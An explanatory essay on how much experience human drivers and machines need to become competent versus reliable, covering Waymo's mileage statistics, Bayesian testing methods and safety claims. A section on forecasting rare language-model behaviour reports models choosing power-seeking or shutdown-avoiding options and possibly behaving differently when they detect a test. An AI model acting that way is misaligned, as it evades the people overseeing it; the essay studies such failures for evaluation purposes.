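Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost reaching Kalra and Paddock's first target. At the 2013 national rate, ordinary traffic would have had about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's crashes had killed nobody, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the national rate. With one death, it would be 1.75. Waymo counts about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and if each had killed one person, the bound would be 2.9. The mileage therefore rules out a death rate much above two and a half times the national rate, but it can't show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers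 do. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes country roads and motorways.

The same miles provide much stronger evidence about serious injuries, because human drivers would have had 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), a post on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug so effective that doctors end the trial early. The evidence on injuries supports this comparison better than the evidence on deaths does.

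Some critics think Kalra and Paddock's test fleet of 100 cars was far too small. Derek Jones, a software researcher, calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, while 100 cars driving around the clock would take 400 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe before allowing its mass use. Data from 100,000 cars would instead show whether a car already in mass use has been safe. Waymo gathered most of its evidence this way, so its passengers and other road users bore the risk while the miles accumulated.

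### Why a short driving test is enough for a person

A learner might drive 15 miles in a 40-minute driving test. By the rule of three, 15 miles without a crash show only that the learner crashes less than once every 5 miles, so the test provides almost no direct evidence of reliability.

A driving test works without direct evidence of how rarely the learner will crash, because millions of people have passed similar tests and governments and insurers have records of what happened next. In New Jersey, about 2.3% of new young drivers crashed in their first month, so the state can make a good forecast for next year's new drivers before any of them has driven unsupervised. The test only has to check that a learner is competent enough to belong to that population. Its members have much the same eyesight, reaction times and fear of getting hurt, and they fail in broadly similar ways.

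American drivers aged 16 and 17 average 27 million miles per fatal crash, and no individual could drive enough to show a rate that low. By the rule of three, one driver would need 81 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take 8,100 years at 10,000 miles a year.

A government can use population records to learn the average risk from new drivers and decide whether to accept it or reduce it with probation and night bans. The records don't make a new driver reliable or identify the individuals who will stay dangerous for years, and the driving test can miss those individuals too.

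A new machine has no such reference population. It might pass the same 40-minute test, but nobody knows how often machines that pass it go on to crash. Littlewood and Strigini considered using a developer's earlier products as the population, but found that the sample is small and that the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. For software, nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two products are. Even if the products were comparable and all n earlier ones had met their reliability targets, the chance that the next would succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for someone with no other information. After ten successes, the next product would still have a one in 12 chance of missing its target.

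Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so the software's driving record can grow far faster than any person's.

### Updates and the limits set out in 1993

That advantage lasts only as long as the software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that every version needs some road testing of its own. Suppose a company drives 200 million miles a year and updates its software every month. Each version is driven about 17 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, the bound for that version is 18 deaths per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

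Discarding all earlier evidence after a small update would be too strict. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and that the only apparent way to be confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a method for carrying evidence over to a new version or a new city, but an assessor still has to justify a belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

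A developer might instead fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the downward trend in failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system tested this way, total testing time grew 11.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. That corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.53, so a tenfold cut in the failure rate would take about 80 times as much testing. Testing reveals the common faults early and leaves the rare ones. In one set of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

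*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aviation requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from bug fixes didn't help. In the six programs Butler and Finelli examined, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend had held perfectly.

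Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a system run for t hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another t hours without one. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to see the system run for a billion hours without one.

One response is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time never credited safety software with less than one failure per 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well. Littlewood and Strigini later rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011). The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for more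 testing.

### Counting lesser failures

Another way to reduce testing is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post in a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, which would need only about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone when no human is driving. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars must face the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and as often.

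The death rate is the crash rate multiplied by the number of deaths per crash. A million miles of testing can measure the crash rate, but the tester has to assume the number of deaths per crash. That number varies even among human drivers. For example, the youngest drivers' crashes are less often fatal than those of mature drivers. A machine's number could differ from the human one by more than that, in either direction, especially if the machine has a rare but deadly fault such as driving past stopped school buses.

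Checking the assumption that a machine's crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' takes as much testing as making the assumption saves. American roads have one death per 174 reported crashes, so by the rule of three, a machine would need about 520 crashes without a death to show that its crashes were no deadlier. Human drivers have that many crashes in 275 million miles, and a car that crashes less often would need to drive even further.

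### Using prior evidence

Developers usually know something about a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate is before testing, and update it with the results. A complete prior contains assumptions nobody can justify, so Zhao and colleagues ask for only a partial one, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. They then use whichever complete prior fits that statement and gives the least support to the claim that failures are rare.

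If nobody dies in n miles, their formula gives a confidence of about

θ·e^(−nε) / (θ·e^(−nε) + (1 − θ)·e^(−np))

Here p is the death rate to be ruled out, ε is the lower rate the designers aimed for, and θ is the prior confidence that they achieved it. The table applies this to a car designed to be 100 times as safe as human drivers.

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as people |
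|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 50% confident in the conclusion before the road test needs almost exactly the distance the rule of three requires. For an assessor who starts at 95%, the test adds nothing because they already believe the conclusion.

A single death greatly increases the number of test miles required. Zhao and colleagues suggest, for example, that no car could have a death rate below 10^(−15) per mile, since a tyre can always fail. With that limit and a prior of 90%, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In the worst case that fits the prior, a car that meets its goal almost never kills anyone, so a death strongly suggests that the car doesn't meet it.

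The conclusion then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can check these by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify a very strong prior for complex software. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information anyway, since "it is better to be candid than conservative". A bound chosen for caution can mislead people who later use it as an estimate.

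Poor records can also make the calculation unreliable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. It found that if a log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to use the log cautiously.

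### Simulating dangerous situations

Most miles contain nothing dangerous, so a simulator can save time by skipping them. In importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then weight each result by how common the situation really is.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in a million, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of these cases. The true rate is then one collision per 100 million trips. Testers would have to simulate 10 billion ordinary trips to see about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. If they simulated only the cases where a pedestrian steps out, they would need only 10,000 runs to see as many. They would then multiply the 1% they observed by one in a million to get the rate per trip.

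This millionfold saving depends on knowing the real frequency. If such pedestrians are three times as common as assumed, the estimate will be a third of the correct value, however many simulations the testers run. Like other simulations, these may also include unrealistic pedestrians and omit dangers that nobody has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up then became more important.

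### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Testers can record only whether a crash happened, but with a language model they can also estimate how likely a given request is to produce a failure. Given the same request many times, a model may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures that had not yet appeared.

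One study measured, for each request in a test set, the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. It then fitted a formula to the ten highest probabilities, in which −ln(Q) falls as a power law in n, where Q is the probability for the worst request in n. For example, if the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, the formula predicts about 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. By the rule of three, 1,000 requests without a failure would show only that fewer than 0.3% of requests fail.

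Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the model's probability of giving a harmful answer to the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used the whole test set instead of its extremes.

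The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas widely used models handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, though checking would be too expensive. They also assumed that people would make the same kinds of requests after release as in the test, but attackers change their requests when one approach fails. A model that detects signs that it is being tested may also behave differently once it is in use.

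## The human and machine figures compared at each threshold

Drivers, surgeons and pilots take much longer to become reliable than to become competent, and so did Google's self-driving cars. The table compares these learners with two kinds of AI system. The figure for the cars' competence comes from a 2012 driving test in Nevada.

| Learner | Unit of experience | Time to competence | Time to reliability | Ratio | Quality of evidence |
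|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New driver | hours of driving | passing the test: 20–70 | crash rate near the mature level: 700–4,000 | 10–200 | good for two years, pieced together after that |
| Surgeon, open prostate removal | operations | operating on patients: 10 or fewer | cancer recurrence levels off: about 250 | 25 or more | good |
| Surgeon, robotic gallbladder removal | operations | not measured | injuries as rare as in keyhole surgery: 300–450 | unknown | fair, since few surgeons did so many |
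| Private pilot | flight hours | licence: about 45 | well past the peak in accident risk: possibly over 2,000 | possibly over 44 | weak |
| Self-driving car (Google, later Waymo) | real miles | state test: 250,000–300,000 | fewer crashes than human drivers: about 20 million | 67–80 | good on crashes, poor on the miles needed |
| KataGo | games against itself | superhuman ordinary play: reached | resisting attackers: not reached | none | good, from direct tests |
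| Language-model agent | examples or tasks | a few examples or a page of instructions | no improvement with practice | none | good up to success rates of about 99% |

In every case with figures for both competence and reliability, reliability took at least ten times as much experience. The ratio for self-driving cars falls in the middle of the range for human drivers. This is a little surprising, because people often say that machines take unusually long to become reliable after an early demonstration. However, the self-driving ratio comes from a single company, whose engineers rebuilt the learning system several times along the way.

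Waymo's 20 million miles served its whole fleet, whereas each person has to learn separately. If each of the 410,230 New Jersey drivers whom Curry and colleagues followed needs 30,000 miles to become reliable, the group needs about 12 billion miles, or 600 times as many as Waymo drove before it opened its service. A machine can therefore need far more miles than any one person and still need fewer than a large group of people needs in total.

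### Driving at three thresholds

**Keeping a lane.** Simons-Morton and Ehsani cite six hours for learning basic car control. This is an upper limit for a person learning to hold a lane, which is the easiest part of car control. Someone who only had to follow a short, empty road at low speed might manage it in ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an assumption, so the human range is wide.

The machine figure comes from Wayve's car, which Kendall and colleagues trained in two ways on 250 metres of private road. A network that worked from raw camera images needed 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and the safety driver had to step in once on the test run. With a second network that compressed each image into a short description, the car needed 11 attempts and 15 minutes, covering 196 metres in all, and then drove the full 250 metres without help.

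These times make the machine look like a faster learner than it was. The team had already found good settings for the learning program in a simulator, an attempt ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h, and the team tested the car on the same road it had trained on.

**Passing a test.** On 1 May 2012, Nevada officials rode through Las Vegas in one of Google's self-driving cars to decide whether to license it for testing. Over 22 km, the car stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and passed a weaving cyclist safely. Harris's *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* used official documents to show that Google chose the route and set limits on the weather, and that the test included no roundabouts. It also reported that engineers had to take control twice, once when the car had braked to a halt at roadworks, whereas a human learner would fail if the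 examiner had to take over twice.

By then, Google's fleet of about ten cars had driven more than 250,000 miles, as Garthwaite (2012) reported in *Google Gets First Driverless Car License*. Time's *300,000* put the total at 300,000 miles later that year. A person who practises for 20 to 70 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour drives 600 to 2,100 miles before the test.

Google's mileage may be too high for this threshold, because its cars had already completed ten 100-mile routes in 2010. But the machine's test was easier than a person's, and a new driver who passes can leave the test centre alone. Google didn't give a public-road ride with nobody at the wheel until 2015, and its cars had already driven more than a million kilometres (about 620,000 miles) by September 2014, according to Harris. If the threshold is driving with nobody else at the wheel, the machine needed at least 300 to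 1,000 times as many miles as a person.

A person reaches a **mature crash rate** after driving 22,000 to 120,000 miles, depending on how strict the standard is. Waymo had driven about 20 million real-world miles by January 2020, the year it opened its driverless service.

| Threshold | Person | Machine | Machine's experience divided by the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lane | 10 minutes to 6 hours | 15 to 37 minutes | 0.04 to 4 |
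| Passing a test | 600 to 2,100 miles | 250,000 to 300,000 miles | 120 to 500 |
| Reaching a mature crash rate | 22,000 to 120,000 miles | about 20 million miles | 170 to 900 |

The machine may have learned lane-keeping faster than a person does. It learns more slowly than a person once the task includes traffic and junctions, and the ratio between the human and machine figures is similar at the two higher thresholds.

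The estimate of 20 million miles could be too high or too low. Waymo's later crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, so its cars probably matched people earlier. If their crash rate fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.5, they would have matched people after about 2 million miles, and the ratio would be only between 17 and 93. But the cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, far too few to measure a crash rate. If they became safer than people only after that year, the count should include more test miles and the ratio would be higher.

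### How much of the gap comes from mismatched thresholds

A novice with 20 hours of practice has driven about 600 miles. Waymo has driven about 291 million miles in total (20 million early miles and 271.3 million driverless miles), or about 490,000 times as many.

If we count 30,000 miles of practice for the person, enough to bring their crash rate within twice the mature rate, the ratio of machine to human driving falls by a factor of 50. Counting only the miles Waymo drove before it opened its service lowers the ratio by another factor of 15. The machine then needs about 670 times as much driving as the person.

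The mismatch in thresholds therefore accounts for a factor of about 730, or roughly half of the gap measured in orders of magnitude. Using 22,000 or 120,000 miles for the person instead of 30,000 puts the share between 48% and 61%. Matching the thresholds makes the machine look far better, but it still trails the human learner by a factor in the hundreds.

### Adding the first 16 years

The ratio also depends on whether the person's count includes childhood. The next table adds 93,000 waking hours of childhood to the 1,000 hours it takes to drive 30,000 miles, and converts the machines' miles to hours at 30 miles an hour.

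| What counts as the machine's experience | Hours | Ratio to the person's 94,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's real miles by January 2020 | 670,000 | 7 |
| All of Waymo's real miles by June 2026 | 9.7 million | 100 |
| Tesla customers' supervised miles by the end of 2025, at least 6 billion | 200 million | 2,100 |
| Waymo's simulated miles by August 2024, taken as 20 billion | 670 million | 7,100 |

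Patel's estimate that the gap is a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000 fits only the last two rows. It holds if every supervised or simulated mile counts as data the machine needed. For Waymo's real driving, the gap shrinks to a factor of between 7 and 100.

Even 7 could be too high or too low, because an hour of childhood isn't equivalent to an hour of driving. Children learn nothing about traffic in most of their waking hours, though in some they learn what a ball rolling into the road might mean. Counting all of childhood also gives absurd results at the lowest threshold. Wayve's network started from random parameters and learned to hold a lane in 15 minutes, so by that count it would be about 370,000 times as sample-efficient as a teenager. A better way to find out what prior experience contributes is to remove it and see how people perform.

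### Games stripped of familiar cues

A game can keep people from using what they already know about objects such as ladders by disguising those objects. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked 40 people to play a simple game without instructions, in which they had to guide a robot past dangers to a princess. They finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another 40 people played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions.

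A program that learned by trial and error, with an added reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million actions for each version. Hiding the pictures therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

The main experiment used a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and monsters. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the game hid or changed | Average time to finish |
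|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Direction of gravity | about 3 minutes |
| Effect of the arrow keys | about 3 minutes |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 minutes |
| What each object was | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces a player could stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| What each object was, using misleading pictures | 6.1 minutes |
| Which surfaces were alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Which things were objects at all | 7.7 minutes |
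| All the visual cues about objects | 20 minutes |

General assumptions, for example that distinct objects are worth exploring and that similar things behave alike, helped people more than knowing that keys open doors. When all the visual cues were removed, people took 11 times as long to finish the game and explored almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising it.

The 11-fold slowdown probably understates the value of prior experience. So many players gave up on the hardest version that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and those who finished may have been better or more patient than average. Players also still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow moves a character left.

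The experiment can't show how much of the human advantage would remain without any prior experience. The larger game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so no machine played it. On versions of the smaller game, hiding meanings, objects or usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, which suggests that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew, rather than because the pictures became more complicated. The program did take nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its type of network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

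Prior experience can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Experience with open prostate removal may have similarly misled surgeons doing the keyhole operation.

### Two hours of Atari

Machines with no prior experience now need far less practice than they did at the time of that study. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a program on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 moves in each, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. The program in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) was the first to beat the human mean and median with so little play.

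EfficientZero V2 learns to predict how each move will change the game and how many points it will bring. Before each move, it tries out the options in this learned model and picks the most promising. It also goes back over old play with its latest model, so it can learn from the same real game several times. The two-hour figure excludes all of this imagined play.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
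|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix contribute more than half of its mean score, so the median is a fairer summary. In Private Eye, where points are rare and a player has to explore purposefully, it achieved 0.1% of the human improvement over random play. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored zero.

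These results show that a network can learn some tasks, though not necessarily all, from scratch about as fast as a person. However, average scores measure competence, not reliability. Wang and colleagues report that their program's lead over rival programs narrows with more play, so a lead with little data may not predict which program would make the fewest errors after a great deal of it.

### Whether any known algorithm could learn like a teenager

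Samuel Knoche argues in the LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that most of the human advantage comes from unfair comparisons. He says the roughly 30 hours of driving lessons only adapt a brain that has already trained for nearly two decades, while the networks in the most striking comparisons start from nothing. He attributes much of the rest to the brain's size, evolved drives, and learning methods like those in EfficientZero V2 that developers have not yet applied widely to language models. He thinks developers could close most of the gap with known methods, but that this would take more computation.

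Byrnes replied that no known algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person even in the fair version of the test. In that version, a general learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then 30 hours of driving with little instruction. He argues that if an algorithm could do this, somebody would have used it by now, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

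Knoche concedes that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a model of the world that transfers to new tasks. He disputes that the method would be easier, partly because the resulting network might be too big for a car's computer. He estimates a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving.

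Even under this fairly optimistic forecast, people need fewer hours of driving to become reliable. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, or 4 to 25 times the 700 to 4,000 hours a person needs.

Byrnes has the stronger argument on present evidence. His argument from what companies have done is indirect, because large-scale training on general video is recent, and the fact that companies haven't tried something doesn't show that it would fail. Waymo has also begun to use models with general pretraining, which is somewhat closer to his proposed test. But "dissolving" the gap would take a demonstration, and nobody has trained a driver this way. The post's case that the gap is smaller than people say is stronger than its case that the gap is gone.

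### The genome and the senses

Evolution could count as part of a person's training, but the genome is too small to store a trained network the size of a leading AI model. Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something more like the settings of the learning process and the goals it works toward.

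He is right that the genome's size limits how much detailed knowledge evolution could pass on, and the genome is even smaller than he says. Each of its 3 billion letters carries two bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes. But a few good starting assumptions can save a learner a lot of data without taking much space. An inborn tendency to attend to moving objects would take up little of the genome, and Dubey's players slowed down fourfold when they could not tell which things were objects.

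Patel also considers whether sensory data explains the human advantage. He estimates that all of a person's senses supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still less than a leading model's training text. He adds that blind and deaf people miss much of this data but are as generally intelligent as everyone else. Knoche counts the signals leaving the eye and concludes that a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information as the largest openly documented text collections contain. The two estimates differ by a factor of several hundred or more, mostly because nobody knows how much of the eye's output is repetition.

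Blind people's intelligence is good evidence that people don't need vast amounts of visual data to reason or use language. It is much weaker evidence about driving, which depends on sight. A person who had just gained sight at 16 would probably not learn to drive in 20 hours.

Patel's stronger point is that even after pretraining, AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn one more programming language. In-context learning only partly answers this, because what a model learns that way doesn't last.

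### What a bigger network would save

The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, which is uncertain, the brain is perhaps 15 to 20 times the size of today's largest models. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same loss, but Patel argues that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

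His figure follows from the Chinchilla formula, in which a network's limited size and its limited data each add a separate amount to the loss. Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way. The loss from limited size is then β/α times the loss from limited data. An infinitely large network removes the first loss, so the second can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the total is back where it started. Since the loss from limited data is proportional to D^(−β), the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

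(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, so Patel's "factor of ~10" is slightly generous to size.

But the calculation assumes a network of a sensible size for its data, and a car's network is limited by the memory of the car's computer. Knoche notes that Tesla's fourth-generation computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. If limited size added ten times as much to the loss as limited data did, an infinitely large network could use about 700 times less data according to the corrected formula, which would cover the whole remaining gap in driving.

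The coincidence proves little, because the constants come from text and nobody outside the companies knows how a driving network's loss divides into components. But it does show that Patel's tenfold limit doesn't settle the question for cars. Waymo's cars already crash less than people while running on computers small enough to carry onboard. Limited size evidently hasn't prevented human-level safety in the cities where they drive, although it may have increased the data needed to reach it.

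The Chinchilla formula may also be the wrong one for brains. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the writer Gwern hypothesises that the brain is a hugely oversized network that learns in very large, noisy steps. Such a network would perform poorly for most of its training and memorise little, then settle on solutions that generalise well. If so, a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would be little help in estimating how much data a brain-sized network needs.

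### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) estimates how reliable people are once they have learned, whereas the ratios so far measure how much experience a learner needs. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. If drivers make 100 decisions a mile, they make about one fatal error per 10 billion decisions. Vance compared this with a text-generating system that its developers had worked to make unusually reliable. That system succeeded 99.997% of the time, and Vance concluded that people were about five orders of magnitude more reliable.

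Vance offers the figure as a rough estimate. The number of decisions is its weakest part, because nothing in driving marks where one decision ends and the next begins. At 30 miles an hour, 100 decisions a mile means one every 1.2 seconds.

Commenters on the post objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions. Someone who drifts out of a lane, for example, usually notices and steers back. Suppose a driver gets one decision in 100 wrong, or about one every mile, and then has four chances to correct it, each with a 99% chance of success. All four attempts fail in one case in 100 million, so a mistake becomes fatal once in 10 billion decisions. A driver who is only 99% reliable at each step would therefore match Vance's figure. This assumes that the four chances are independent, which they are not for someone who has fallen asleep.

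A text generator in Vance's comparison gets no such second chance, because each faulty output counts as a failure. One commenter suggested that an image classifier could also become much more reliable if it could answer "I don't know", much as a driver slows down on seeing something strange. Another doubted that networks could do this well without a lot of engineering for each task.

Road and car design also explains some of the low rate of fatal errors. Engineers have spent a century adding protections against human mistakes, such as barriers, wide lanes and airbags, so many errors cause only a dent or no damage. Counting police-reported crashes instead of deaths removes part of this effect. Drivers aged 30 to 59 have about 3.2 such crashes per million miles, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, or one per about 31 million decisions. That is over 300 times Vance's rate for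 fatal errors, and it still excludes mistakes that didn't lead to a collision.

Other commenters pointed out that the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so an alert driver does better than average. The average is still the right standard for a machine that would replace drivers of every kind, but a machine that mostly replaces sober taxi drivers has to meet a higher standard.

Vance's unit gives a different result for machines in 2026. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles. At the same 100 decisions a mile, that is one in 9 billion decisions, compared with a human benchmark of one in 470 million. The networks inside the cars almost certainly make mistakes far more often than once in 9 billion decisions. As with people, most of the reliability probably comes from catching those mistakes in time.

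## Which measure a safety claim needs

A developer who calls an AI system safe may mean that it rarely causes harm, that nobody can use it to do something dangerous, or that it will handle conditions it has never encountered. Good evidence for one of these claims can be nearly useless for another.

| Safety claim | Most relevant measure |
|---|---|
| The system does little harm in wide use | failure rate × exposure × severity |
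| Nobody can use it for a particular dangerous task | chance of at least one success in many attempts, and time to competence |
| It will cope with new conditions | experience needed, and failures along the way, before it is reliable again |
| It is as safe as a careful person | rate of serious failure compared with that of a stated group of people |

### Harm in wide use

An AI system that fails once in 10,000 tasks and handles a billion tasks a day fails 100,000 times a day. Most of those failures may only waste someone's time. But if one in 1,000 of them permanently destroys a record, people lose 100 records a day.

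The developer could reduce that to one a day by making failures 100 times rarer. Backups that restore 99 of every 100 lost records would have the same effect, probably at much lower cost. The failure rate alone would not show that improvement, because the backups reduce the severity of failures.

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues told the US government that they expect agents acting without human review in areas such as critical infrastructure to need a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. They write that no current agent comes close. The number of failures this range allows depends on how many tasks the agents perform. A billion tasks a day would produce 1 million daily failures at 99.9% and 10,000 at 99.999%, while an agent that makes 300 decisions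 a day at a power station would fail about once a year at 99.999%. The researchers also cite IEC 61508, an industrial standard that sets stricter failure targets where the consequences are worse.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes some of its claims in terms of expected harm, including that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions) is low. It also claims that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. This second claim is about the whole model, so it fits the formula less easily. Millions of ordinary tasks without trouble may be only weak evidence for it, and if it is wrong, every copy of the model has the problem.

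### Dangerous capabilities

An attacker may need only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports its cybersecurity results as successes out of ten attempts. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which AISI said no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A 30% success rate would be poor for an employee, but it would give an attacker a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

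Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked and the failures don't harm the plan. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt worked, but a person following a model's instructions for making a pathogen might not discover a wrong step for weeks, so they would need a more reliable model.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons don't include a success rate. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Omitting the rate is reasonable when a single success would be a disaster, but evaluators then have to judge how often advice must be right to count as meaningful help.

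METR's headline figure, by contrast, is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. METR chose 50% because that estimate changes least when the set of tasks changes slightly. The figure is well suited to tracking progress and somewhat useful for anticipating what a persistent attacker could do, but much less useful for deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder than showing that it has one. Ten failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. A model that can learn a task from a page of instructions might also gain the capability after the test, if someone gives it instructions that the testers didn't provide. In that case, sample efficiency is part of the danger, so time to competence is the right measure.

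### Unfamiliar conditions

Speed of learning also matters when a system encounters something new. If each of 1,000 driverless cars passes an unfamiliar kind of roadworks once a day and mishandles it 1% of the time, the fleet makes 10 mistakes a day. The mistakes continue for a month if engineers need 300 examples to correct the software, but for only a day if they need 10.

A low failure rate in one place doesn't establish how well a system will work in another. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex road network. A car could instead recognise when it can't handle a situation and stop, which requires less learning than handling it. But the committee also heard that hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres can be dangerous, so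 stopping isn't always safe.

### The legal standard for driverless cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles designed to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without the cars.

A system can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. If a driverless taxi were as safe per mile as a careful driver, but most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, it would meet the first aim and still add crashes to the roads.

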